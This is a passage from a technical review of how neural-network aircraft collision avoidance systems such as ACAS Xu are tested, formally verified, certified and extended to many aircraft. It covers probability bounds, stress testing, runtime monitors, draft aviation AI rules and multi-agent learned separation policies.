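Flight experience alone cannot verify collision rates as low as those at the bottom of this table. According to Katz and colleagues' review, jet transports now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours and fly more than 75 million hours a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new system is at least as safe, the world's jets would have to fly with it for nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, which would take about 26 years.

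Simulation can cover three billion encounters if the controller and the aircraft model are simple. At 10,000 encounters a second, it would take three and a half days. The detailed F-16 model is much slower. At the speed Sheikhi and colleagues report, simulating one minute of flight for two aircraft takes about 2.2 seconds, so three billion one-minute encounters would take about 200 years of processor time, not including the decision module's own simulations. Engineers would also have to restart the count whenever they changed the network.

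Even a correct bound may leave a serious flaw undiscovered. Bak and Tran found an average of 0.07 NMACs per batch for vertically converging aircraft, so a single batch would have had about a 93 percent chance of containing none. A batch with none would have given a bound of 2 in a million, which is correct because the actual rate was about 5 in 100 million. The backward search, however, did find an NMAC of this kind.

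The bound also covers only the encounters that the encounter model generates, in the proportions it generates them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that testing alone is not sufficient for assurance. That seems right for collision avoidance, mostly because nobody can test the encounter model to one part in a billion.

### Biased sampling and stress testing

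Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If $P(x)$ is the probability of encounter $x$ in the encounter model and $Q(x)$ its probability in the biased sample, the estimate is

$$\hat P(\text{NMAC})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ ends in an NMAC}]$$

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a fast head-on approach, one in 100 of those ends in an NMAC, and no other encounter does. The true probability of an NMAC is one in a million, and 100,000 ordinary trials would probably produce none. If half of the 100,000 trials are head-on approaches instead, about 500 end in an NMAC. Each counts as 1/5,000 of an NMAC, because the sample contains 5,000 times too many head-on approaches. The estimate is about one in a million, with a standard error of about 5 percent.

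It is hard to know which encounters are dangerous. The cross-entropy method estimates this over several rounds, each time shifting the sample towards the kinds of encounter that came closest to failure. This could fail for the ACAS Xu networks. Nearly all the NMACs in Bak and Tran's random simulations involved a slow ownship, so a sampler fitted to them would concentrate on slow aircraft and be even less likely to produce the NMAC with a fast ownship that the backward search found.

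Stress testing looks for failures without estimating their overall probability. In the simplest version, engineers vary climb rates, accelerations and miss distances by hand to create difficult encounters. Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to steer the simulation towards an NMAC along the most probable route. If one route requires three accelerations by the intruder, each with a one-in-ten chance, and another requires eight, the first is 100,000 times more likely, and the algorithm should choose it. Aircraft collision avoidance was one of the method's first uses.

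This search addresses the complaint about worst-case proofs because engineers see the most likely failures first. But it is not exhaustive, so an NMAC may still exist even if the search finds none. The 3/N rule also does not apply, because the trials are neither independent nor typical of real traffic.

### A proved bound on the collision probability

Katz and colleagues' 2021 method combines the two kinds of evidence. It keeps the encounter probabilities but covers every state, so it gives a guaranteed upper bound on collision risk under the model. They applied it to a version of the VerticalCAS networks that also receives the intruder's climb rate.

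1. **Find the possible advisories.** The method starts with one cell that covers all inputs and uses a verification tool to find which advisories the network can output in it. If there is more than one, it splits the cell and repeats, down to a minimum size. It first runs the network at the corners, and if these already disagree, it splits without calling the tool. This took 11 minutes, against an estimated four and a half hours with equally small cells everywhere.
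2. **Work backwards from the NMAC.** Cells that touch the NMAC zone get a probability of 1. Each remaining cell gets its value from the cells that the aircraft can reach one second later.
3. **Refine where it matters.** If the cells reachable from one cell have very different probabilities, or its possible advisories do, the method splits that cell and recalculates.

The second step makes two pessimistic choices. If $A_c$ is the set of advisories possible in cell $c$, $p_i$ the probability of the $i$-th combination of accelerations, and $C_i(a)$ the set of cells that this combination can lead to after advisory $a$, then

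$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\ \sum_i p_i \max_{c'\in C_i(a)}P(c')$$

The outer maximum assumes that the network picks the worst advisory it could issue anywhere in the cell, and the inner maximum assumes that the aircraft end up in the worst cell they could reach.

Suppose the previous advisory was a climb and the intruder flies steadily. The ownship then follows one of three accelerations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Within the cell, the network may output either "climb" or "clear of conflict". The last three columns list the highest NMAC probability among the cells that each acceleration can lead to.

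| Next advisory | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Clear of conflict | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

The cell's value is 0.058, even if the network outputs "clear of conflict" only in one corner of it.

These choices add up over 40 seconds, so the result depends heavily on the refinement. In one test, the intruder was descending at 90 feet per second. The bound on the NMAC probability 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation changed with the refinement as follows.

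| Refinement in step 3 | Cells | Time (s) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Coarse | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Fine | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Fine, also splitting by advisory | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

For the full model, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The NMAC probability is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight, and at most 0.0605 from any starting state. These bounds apply to the worst starting state and assume that the aircraft are certain to lose horizontal separation, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.45 in 10,000 from simulation, which is an average over many mostly harmless encounters.

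They are still high. A rough calculation from the published parameters, which is not in the study, shows how high. Suppose both aircraft start level at the same altitude and the system never alerts. The model's random accelerations alone then spread their vertical separation after 40 seconds over a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1,360 feet. The chance that it ends up below 100 feet is about

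$$\frac{200}{1360\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.059$$

The proved bound of 0.0473 is only a fifth lower than the risk without an avoidance system, so it guarantees a risk ratio of at most about 0.8 for level flight. The networks presumably do much better, and Katz and colleagues expect that more computing power would tighten the bound. For now, the proof shows little more than that the networks are better than having no avoidance system in this case.

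The model also assumes that each second's accelerations are independent of earlier ones, which does not hold for real pilots. Its delay is also short, because the ownship follows its previous advisory for only one second. However, the analysis exposed an error early on in how the networks handled the limits of their input range, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### Probabilities for a single output

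More recent work calculates a probability for a single run of the network, without modeling the aircraft's motion. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, as they would with typical sensor noise, and calculate how likely the output is to satisfy a given property.

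Their method divides the inputs into boxes and uses a verification tool to label each one safe, unsafe or undecided. The probability of a box is easy to calculate from the Gaussian distribution. If $H^s$ are the safe boxes and $H^u$ the unsafe ones, the true probability of a safe output lies between

$$L=\sum P(H^s) \quad\text{and}\quad U=1-\sum P(H^u)$$

At each step, the method picks the undecided box with the highest probability. It runs the network on sample points in that box, keeps mainly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fits a regression tree to them to choose where to cut the box.

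Li and colleagues tested nine of the ACAS Xu networks on the second property from the Reluplex study. Their upper and lower bounds on the probability that the property holds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart, and the analysis took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network. An earlier tool, ProbStar, left wider gaps and took longer, but it ran on ordinary processors while the new method used a graphics card. For one network, the probability is between 92.3 and 97.2 percent, so the property fails for at least 2.8 percent of the inputs. The 2017 result showed only that the property fails somewhere.

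The meaning of these failures is less clear. In the Reluplex study, "clear of conflict" must not have the worst score, but Li and colleagues say it must not have the best score, a rule that would make little sense at long range. The high probabilities fit the original version better, so Li and colleagues may have misdescribed it. In either version, a failure is not an NMAC. A gap of 1.5 points is far too wide for a system whose failures should be rarer than one in a million, though the method could help engineers identify which networks need more work.

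### How ACAS Xa gained approval

The developers of ACAS X used simulation to design the system as well as to evaluate the final version. Over 15 months, they repeatedly simulated it, measured its NMAC probability and alert rates, and adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimiser.

The ACAS Xa team used flight tests to check the simulator against reality, find performance problems and hear what pilots thought of the alerts. In two campaigns, the team flew 279 scripted encounters. These flights could not measure collision risk, because the test plan kept the aircraft safely apart at all times. Even 279 random encounters without an NMAC would have shown only that the failure probability was below about 1.1 percent. Airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months in ordinary traffic, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

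The approval had several stages. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published performance standards after committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers discussed the results. For ACAS X, these standards include the decision logic as computer code. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issued an order telling manufacturers how to build compliant equipment, and each installation needs its own airworthiness approval. Aircraft in service broadcast every resolution advisory, so regulators can look for faults.

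A manufacturer of ACAS Xa implements logic that others have already evaluated. A neural network trained to replace its lookup table would be a new implementation, and the developer would have to show either that the network behaves like the standard or that it is safe independently of the standard. A safety net is meant to make it easier to show that the network behaves like the standard.

In 2026 the US company Reliable Robotics completed a similar flight test of its detect-and-avoid system, which detects other aircraft and helps an uncrewed aircraft avoid them. The system is based on ACAS X and advises a remote pilot. AVweb reports that the company tested the hardware in a simulator and flew scripted encounters around Hollister Municipal Airport in California under an FAA contract. The tests examined whether the alerts and manoeuvre guidance still suit a remote pilot when the aircraft moves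 from en route airspace into airport traffic, where other aircraft are routinely close.

According to the company, the flights further validated how ACAS X changes its behaviour between the two kinds of airspace, and RTCA's committees have received the data. The report gives no number of encounters, separation distances or alert rates, and does not mention a neural network. The tests provide evidence about ACAS X in a new setting, but do not show how well a compressed or learned version would perform.

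### Draft rules for neural networks

Certification of ordinary avionics software relies on traceability. Developers link each function to a written requirement and test that the software meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. A neural network's behaviour comes from training data instead, so developers cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement.

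The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. They cover two of its AI levels: Level 1, which assists people, and Level 2, which can act automatically under human oversight. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* adds that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

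These rules are not in force. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The 3 June 2026 version of EASA's concept paper, which is technical guidance, goes further by adding reinforcement learning and Level 3, in which a person may be present only remotely or not at all. A network that turned an uncrewed aircraft without waiting for a pilot would probably fall under Level 3. But this version is also a draft. EASA (2026) calls it "Proposed Issue 03" and asked for comments by 12 August.

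Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the engineering organisation SAE International calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its June annual report, and its working group's page gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

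According to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning in networks that stay fixed after training, and only functions up to design assurance level C. These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. A network trained to copy the ACAS Xu table meets the first condition, but one trained by reinforcement learning does not, nor does one that retrains during operation, like the one on Phan and colleagues' rover. The second condition could exclude even the network that copies the table, if a wrong turn by an aircraft without a pilot on board is judged serious enough to require level A or B.

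In the United States, the FAA has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance that sets out principles and priorities, so a manufacturer cannot certify a network by following it. Researchers are still studying what the evidence should look like. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues build a structured safety argument for a hypothetical AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) names collision avoidance as a promising application but finds that it is uncertain how to certify it with confidence.

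ASTM International, another standards organisation, has already published a standard for runtime assurance, F3269. It describes how to constrain a complex function with a monitor and a backup, much as in the Simplex architecture. It covers the surrounding system and does not explain how to show that a network is safe by itself.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects: defined requirements, suitable training data, verification, robustness tests and monitoring in service, all within a declared range of operating conditions. EASA does not require a formal proof or specify an acceptable collision probability in the paper. A developer could plausibly use a formal proof for the states near a collision and simulation for the rest.

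### Does a runtime monitor lower the assurance demanded of the network?

In principle it does, because the required level depends on what happens when a component fails. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) shows this with a network that reads airport signs.

| Use of the same network | Assurance level |
|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can also see them | D |
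| Warns the pilot and brakes if there is no reaction, with the pilot able to override | C |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft along the taxiway | B or A |

If a trusted monitor catches every dangerous advisory, a faulty network causes unnecessary interventions and delays, which are less serious than a collision, so a lower assurance level for the network would be reasonable. This may be the only practical route at first for a function that needs level A or B overall, because the draft of ED-324 does not cover levels above C.

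Regulators have so far endorsed the reasoning only in general terms. In its September paper, EASA says that assurance should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It adds that a tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, but this applies to tools that aviation organisations use in their work, not to equipment that controls an aircraft. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the gaps in AI assurance "without architectural mitigation". This suggests that it sees a protective design around the network as part of the answer, but it does not say how much a monitor could lower the assurance level required of the network.

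The risk reduction credited to a monitor should depend on whether it fails independently of the network. Suppose the network gives a dangerous advisory in one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous advisory in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one encounter in a million. But if a tenth of the dangerous advisories result from a wrong intruder position that the monitor also receives, and it misses them for that reason, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Making the monitor's software more reliable would hardly lower this rate, because most of the misses come from the wrong input.

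Other components must provide the assurance that the network no longer needs. In classical Simplex, the monitor and the backup controller would have to meet the full level. In Black-Box Simplex, the backup could meet a lower level, but the decision module, including its aircraft model and integrator, could not. Sheikhi and colleagues' Python simulation would need a great deal of work to meet that standard.

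## Coordinating many aircraft

Most of the proofs and risk estimates described so far concern an ownship and a single intruder. In real traffic, several aircraft can be in range at once, and a guarantee for every pair does not imply a guarantee for the group.

### Two correct advisories that conflict

Suppose the ownship flies north at 600 feet per second. Intruder A is 12,000 feet ahead, flying straight towards it at the same speed. Intruder B flies alongside A, 1,200 feet east of A. All three are at the same altitude.

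Against A alone, "strong right" is correct because the ownship would pass A at about 1,550 feet. Against B alone, "clear of conflict" is correct because the ownship would pass B at 1,200 feet without turning. The ownship cannot follow both advisories, and neither is safe with both aircraft present. If it flies straight, it hits A. If it keeps turning right, it passes B at about 390 feet, which is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A strong left turn would clear A by 1,550 feet and B by about 2,700, but neither pairwise advisory is a left turn.

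After the ownship has turned right for five seconds, no combination of turns can avoid an NMAC. Even an immediate strong left turn takes it past B at a distance of only about 420 feet.

The pairwise advisories are not mistakes. Each is right for an ownship that has only one intruder to deal with.

### Pairs, state variables and combinations

A group of $n$ aircraft contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The table also shows the number of state variables if each aircraft has only a two-dimensional position and a heading, and the number of ways to assign each aircraft one of the five ACAS Xu advisories.

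| Aircraft | Pairs | State variables | Combinations of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 125 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 78,125 |
| 15 | 105 | 45 | about 30 billion |

Checking a given plan for 15 aircraft is easy because it only requires calculating 105 distances at each moment. Finding a plan, or proving that one exists from every state, is much harder. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (Singh, Feng and Bansal, 2024) puts the limit of grid-based reachability analysis at about five state variables. In its example of a robot with five, the largest grid that fitted in memory had 19 million points. At the same average resolution, a grid for three aircraft, with nine variables in total, would need about 13 trillion points.

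### Utility fusion

ACAS Xu's method of combining the scores for several intruders, described earlier, is called utility fusion. Julian and colleagues describe two versions, one that adds up the scores and one that considers only the worst-case intruder. With invented costs for the example above, where lower is better, the result could look like this:

| Advisory | Intruder A | Intruder B | Sum | Higher of the two |
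|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong right | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Strong left | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The sum selects strong left, the safe turn. The worst-case version also selects strong left if it takes the higher cost for each advisory. If it instead uses the best advisory against the most dangerous intruder alone, the ownship turns right.

The sum can be too optimistic, because each score assumes that from the next second on, the ownship will do whatever is best for that intruder alone. If $C_i(s'_i,a')$ is the cost of the next advisory $a'$ with respect to intruder $i$, then

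$$\sum_i \min_{a'} C_i(s'_i,a')\;\le\;\min_{a'}\sum_i C_i(s'_i,a')$$

Fusion relies on the left side, but the ownship can carry out only one advisory at a time, so the right side gives the penalty it faces. Suppose that one second from now, only a right turn avoids A and only a left turn avoids B, and the penalty for an NMAC is 100. The left side is then 0 and the right side is 100.

In the three-aircraft example, suppose the aircraft are ten seconds from meeting. If B were the only intruder, turning right for one second would do little harm, because the ownship could still turn back. B's cost for strong right might therefore be 1.5 instead of 8. The sum for strong right would then fall to 2.5, below the 3 for strong left, and the ownship would begin the wrong turn. Fusion may correct the mistake, since the scores change every second, but it is not guaranteed to do so within five seconds.

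Adding scores also counts the alert penalty once per intruder. Suppose that, for a nearby intruder, clear of conflict has a cost of 5 and strong left has a cost of 1, while 14 distant intruders each add 0.3 to the cost of any turn. Strong left then has a total cost of 5.2, compared with 5 for clear of conflict, so the ownship flies straight on towards the nearby intruder. Designers can correct for this particular effect and use simulations to measure how well fusion works overall.

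### One plan for the whole group

Black-Box Simplex checks one plan for all the aircraft together, so a plan that avoids one aircraft by turning into another fails the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this approach.

This requires one decision module that has the position of every aircraft and issues commands that every aircraft follows. The module needs little data, since the 240 state variables of 15 F-16s fit into less than a kilobyte and it needs them only once every two seconds. Reliable communication is harder to achieve, because an aircraft that misses a message may fly a different plan from the rest.

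Running a copy of the module on each aircraft would remove the single point of failure, but the copies could disagree. For example, one copy might finish its check in time and accept the new plan, while another runs out of time and keeps the stored one. Each plan is safe if every aircraft follows it, but nobody has checked whether it is safe for some aircraft to follow one plan and the rest the other. The copies would have to agree on whether to accept the new plan before any aircraft acted on that decision.

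Operators would also have to trust the module with their aircraft. They would have to share their escape plans and accept rejections caused by other companies' aircraft, but they would not need to reveal how their controllers work, since the module treats the controllers as black boxes.

### When an aircraft joins

The safety theorem requires an initial plan that is permanently safe for the whole group. When a sixteenth aircraft arrives, the stored plan for the first 15 contains no commands for it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the larger group until the module has a joint plan for all 16.

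If the 15 aircraft keep to their stored plan, the module doesn't have to recheck the 105 distances between them. The newcomer needs its own escape plan that stays clear of all 15, so the module only has to check 15 new pairs. If those pairs pass, the two plans together form the initial plan for 16 aircraft, and the theorem applies again.

The check has to happen early because two aircraft flying towards each other at 807 feet per second each close about 97,000 feet, or 16 nautical miles, in one minute. A newcomer that makes contact from closer than that may already be inside the space that the group's escape plans use. A drone could hover until the module admits it, but a fixed-wing aircraft would have to circle elsewhere. If no compatible plan exists, the newcomer remains an intruder outside the group's control.

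### A separate Simplex for each vehicle

The same group at Stony Brook University had earlier proposed a local alternative in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020). Each vehicle has its own advanced controller, verified baseline controller and decision module, and uses only the states of its neighbours. Vehicles switch to their baseline controllers independently, so a conflict between two of them does not interrupt the others.

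The local modules use barrier functions, which an earlier section described for a single aircraft. For two robots $i$ and $j$, the function is

$$h_{ij}=\sqrt{4\bar a\,(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert-d_{\min})}-\Delta v$$

where $\bar a$ is the greatest acceleration of each robot, $d_{\min}$ the minimum distance and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. If $h_{ij}$ is zero or positive, the robots can stop approaching each other in time, provided both brake as hard as possible. In the main test, $\bar a$ is 5, $d_{\min}$ is 2 and the top speed is 2.5. Two robots driving head-on at top speed close at 5 and need a distance of $5^2/(4\times5)=1.25$ to stop, so they must start braking at least 3.25 apart.

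The barrier function sets a limit on the two robots' combined accelerations:

$$P_{ij}u_i+Q_{ij}u_j\le b_{ij}$$

A central controller could satisfy the joint constraint on two robots with any suitable pair of commands. Robots that cannot communicate their plans need a fixed rule, so the architecture splits the limit in half. Robot $i$ ensures that $P_{ij}u_i\le b_{ij}/2$, and robot $j$ does the same for its part. If both comply, the joint constraint holds, but the split rules out some safe solutions. For example, if avoiding a collision takes a total deceleration of 6, each robot must contribute 3, even if one can provide only 2 because of another neighbour and the other could provide 4.

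Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 robots moving as a flock for 50 seconds. The flocking controller alone repeatedly violated the minimum distance. Adding the architecture prevented all violations and cut the time the flock took to settle from 40 seconds to about 18. The backups were in control only 2.47 percent of the time on average. The comparison used one starting arrangement.

The safety theorem assumes that every vehicle runs the architecture, senses its neighbours accurately and starts in a recoverable state. It also needs each vehicle to have at least one command that satisfies the constraints from all its neighbours, and the definition of a recoverable state does not ensure this. Suppose one robot stands still while two others approach it at top speed from the left and the right, each 2.4 away. With the parameters above,

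$$h=\sqrt{4\times5\times0.4}-2.5\approx0.33$$

so both pairs count as recoverable. But this assumes that the middle robot accelerates away from its neighbour, and it cannot accelerate left and right at once. If it stays where it is, each of the other robots needs 0.625 to stop and has only 0.4. Dodging sideways isn't enough either. Whatever the three robots do, one pair will be less than 2 apart after 0.3 seconds.

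This counterexample comes from a calculation with the published parameters, not from the simulations. A group of aircraft that starts with plenty of space may never get into such a position. But the counterexample shows that the barrier functions do not remove the problem found with the advisories for intruders A and B.

### Contracts between agents

A shield removes unsafe actions from an agent's options before the agent chooses. A purely local shield has to account for anything the other agents might do, which can make it very restrictive. Suppose two aircraft approach a point where their routes merge. Each can go or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is both going at once. Neither aircraft's local shield can guarantee that the other will wait, so both shields forbid going and both aircraft wait.

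*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with promises. If the second aircraft promises to wait, the first aircraft's shield can allow it to go. A contract contains one promise from each agent, and each agent may rely on the others' promises.

This reasoning is circular, so the contract's promises must be checked together. The method first confirms that keeping every promise would satisfy the safety requirement. It then lists every state of the system along with the status of each promise, and deletes the states in which a promise is broken. A remaining state is kept only if each agent can be given a set of one or more options such that every combination of choices from those sets leads to a remaining state. The method deletes states that fail this test and repeats the test until nothing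 changes. Adalat and colleagues prove that if the starting state remains, the agents stay safe as long as each picks from its permitted options. The agents don't need to communicate about individual moves, but each must be able to work out its own options from what it observes.

A learning algorithm can choose whichever certified contract gives the best team performance. The six benchmarks include a platoon of cars but no aircraft. Applying the method to air traffic would be difficult because the safety proof allows a change of contract only when the simulation restarts, and air traffic runs continuously. Each contract also covers a fixed set of agents, so every arriving aircraft would need a new contract certified in advance.

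Shields become much weaker when agents can see only part of the situation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) tests shields for agents that move on a small grid without communicating. Each shield keeps track of the states that are consistent with what its agent has seen. The table gives the results for three agents that move at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles.

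| Shield | Range of view (cells) | Collisions | No safe action available | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, but the permissive one sometimes had no action that was certain to be safe. A grid test can record this as a separate outcome, but an aircraft in flight still has to do something. The cautious shield avoids the problem mostly by keeping the agents in place, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do. Extending the view by one cell helped far more than making the shield more cautious.

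### Learned policies for separation

Another line of research uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to train aircraft in traffic from the start. Many simulated aircraft learn by trial and error to keep apart in the same airspace, usually sharing one network. Most of this work concerns separation assurance, which acts earlier than collision avoidance and uses larger distances. If separation assurance fails, an onboard system such as ACAS X would still have to prevent a collision.

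Early networks had a fixed number of inputs, so they could handle only a limited number of intruders. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, use a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It accepts any number of intruders, treating each like a word in a sentence, and combines the information about them into one decision. Every second, each aircraft speeds up or slows down by 5 knots, or holds its speed. The aircraft follow fixed routes and can hover.

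Aziz and Wei trained the network on two crossing routes with up to 20 aircraft and then tested it on three layouts it had not seen. The table gives the results of their best network in the densest traffic for each layout. Loss of separation means coming within 5 nautical miles, and the times are totals over all pairs of aircraft.

| Airspace | Aircraft present at once | NMACs per episode | Loss of separation per episode (s) |
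|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 11 or more | 0.000 | 4,060 |
| Three merging routes | 11 or more | 0.002 | 79 |
| Merging routes and an intersection | 11 or more | 0.000 | 215 |
| Random routes | 7 or more | 0.009 | 3,626 |

The network transferred well to the orderly layouts, but on random routes, fewer aircraft spent a total of about an hour per episode in loss of separation. Averaged over all densities on the random routes, aircraft controlled by an older design without the transformer spent slightly less time too close together (1,486 seconds against 1,569) but had four times as many NMACs. Aziz and Wei acknowledge that changing speed is a weak remedy when routes cross at arbitrary places. The random-route figures may be too favourable, because the simulator could remove an aircraft that had lost separation if that aircraft was able to slow to a stop.

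With a larger version of the network, there were no NMACs on random routes. Each result covers 1,000 episodes and three separately trained copies of the network. Even if each copy ran 1,000 episodes, for 3,000 in total, the true NMAC rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 episodes by the 3/N rule.

In the study above, every aircraft uses the same policy, but competing companies will not share theirs. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each near Dallas. Company A's drones are faster and can detect others at 1,000 metres, while company B's can detect them at 750 metres. The drones fly four routes through two merging points and an intersection, and each company trains its own network without seeing the other's. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) here means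 that two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

| Company A | Company B | NMACs per episode | Flight time A (min) | Flight time B (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Learned | Rules | 0.006 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Two learned policies had 71 percent fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than two sets of hand-written rules, but flights took almost a quarter longer. About three quarters of the remaining NMACs were between drones of different companies. Sharifi and colleagues write that most of them happened at the merging points, although their table lists all of them at the intersection.

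The safest combination was one company using a learned policy and the other following fixed rules. This is likely because the rules stay the same during training, so the learning company can adapt to them. When both companies learn, each has to adapt to a policy that keeps changing. The mixed combination also had the fewest NMACs when both companies had the stronger drones, at 0.14 per episode, compared with 0.30 for two learned policies.

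Company B's flights took longer than company A's in all three cases, partly because B's drones are slower. With identical drones, the company using rules finished about 8 percent sooner than the one with the learned policy, so a company that trains its drones to give way may have longer flights while every company benefits from the added safety.

None of these policies comes close to what a certified system would need. Two learned policies produced 0.22 NMACs in about 2.7 hours of combined flight time, or one every 12 flight hours. The scenario is deliberately congested and has no onboard collision avoidance, so the rate in real deliveries could differ. Training alone reduced the number of NMACs but did not rule them out.

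### Adding a safety filter to a learned policy

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) combines a learned policy with a safety filter that uses reachability analysis to correct dangerous commands. Training also penalizes the policy for entering situations in which the constraints for different neighbours conflict. This penalty is meant to keep the aircraft out of positions like that of the robot caught between two others, where no correction would satisfy every constraint. The paper tests the method on simulated air taxis, among other vehicles.

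With the filter, the only safety violations in the simulations occurred during training, when some aircraft started in states that were already unsafe. Policies trained with the filter consistently outperformed those trained without it. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, by contrast, a network trained on a backup's corrections became useless without the backup. The two results are compatible, because a policy that always flies with its filter can rely on it, although its safety then depends entirely on the filter.

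A filter for three aircraft could in principle account for all of them together, if engineers could compute the reachable set. Singh and colleagues train a neural network to do this without a grid. For every state $x$ and time $t$, the network estimates

$$V(x,t)=\sup_{u}\ \min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l(x(\tau))$$

where $l$ is positive when all the aircraft are far enough apart. $V$ therefore measures how close to failure the group gets before time $T$ under the best possible steering, and a negative value means that a violation is unavoidable. The researchers build the known final value into the formula as $V_\theta(x,t)=l(x)+(T-t)\,O_\theta(x,t)$, so the network only has to learn the correction $O_\theta$. At time $T$ the correction vanishes and the result is exact.

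The network makes errors elsewhere, so a statistical test estimates their size and lowers all the values accordingly. After this correction, 68.6 percent of the states still counted as safe, with a violation rate of about one in 10,000. The previous method reached 62.3 percent. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

But the aircraft in this test are very agile. If the safety distance is scaled to 500 feet and the speed to 600 feet per second, they turn at about 31 degrees per second, ten times the rate of a strong ACAS Xu advisory, and the analysis covers only the next two seconds. It also assumes that all three aircraft steer cooperatively. The result shows that a nine-variable problem is computable, but it does not yet provide a filter for real traffic. Modeling 15 aircraft the same way would require 45 variables.

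### Roundabouts with a proof

A manoeuvre designed by hand can avoid most of this computation. If several aircraft fly around the same circle of radius $R$ in the same direction and at the same speed, two of them that are an angle $\delta$ apart on the circle always stay at a distance of

$$d=2R\sin(\delta/2)$$

The same formula applies to any number of aircraft. On a circle with the 15,400-foot radius calculated earlier for the F-16s, 15 evenly spaced aircraft would stay 6,400 feet apart. The difficult part is getting onto and off the circle. In 2009 Platzer and Clarke used differential dynamic logic to prove the safety of a complete roundabout manoeuvre with curved entry and exit paths. The aircraft must agree on a circle and follow the procedure. In the Black-Box Simplex tests, the aircraft formed a roundabout without such an agreement, so their safety depended on the module's checks.

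Loos, Renshaw and Platzer went further in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (2013), proving that a class of local controllers keeps any number of aircraft apart, even if new ones approach a manoeuvre in progress without knowing about it. The proof applies to all aircraft that follow the rules, rather than examining 105 pairs or 45 variables, so it doesn't need repeating when another aircraft joins.

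Each aircraft has its own disc of airspace, large enough to circle in. As long as the discs do not overlap, every aircraft can start circling at any moment without coordinating with the others. Each one only has to assume that the others follow the same rule.

This independence requires a lot of airspace. In the initial plan of the 15-aircraft Black-Box Simplex test, neighbouring circles overlap because their centres are only about 19,800 feet apart. Giving each F-16 its own circle with 1,500 feet to spare would require a starting formation about 152,000 feet across instead of 90,000. The aircraft also could not all cross near the centre at once, which they did in the simulation.

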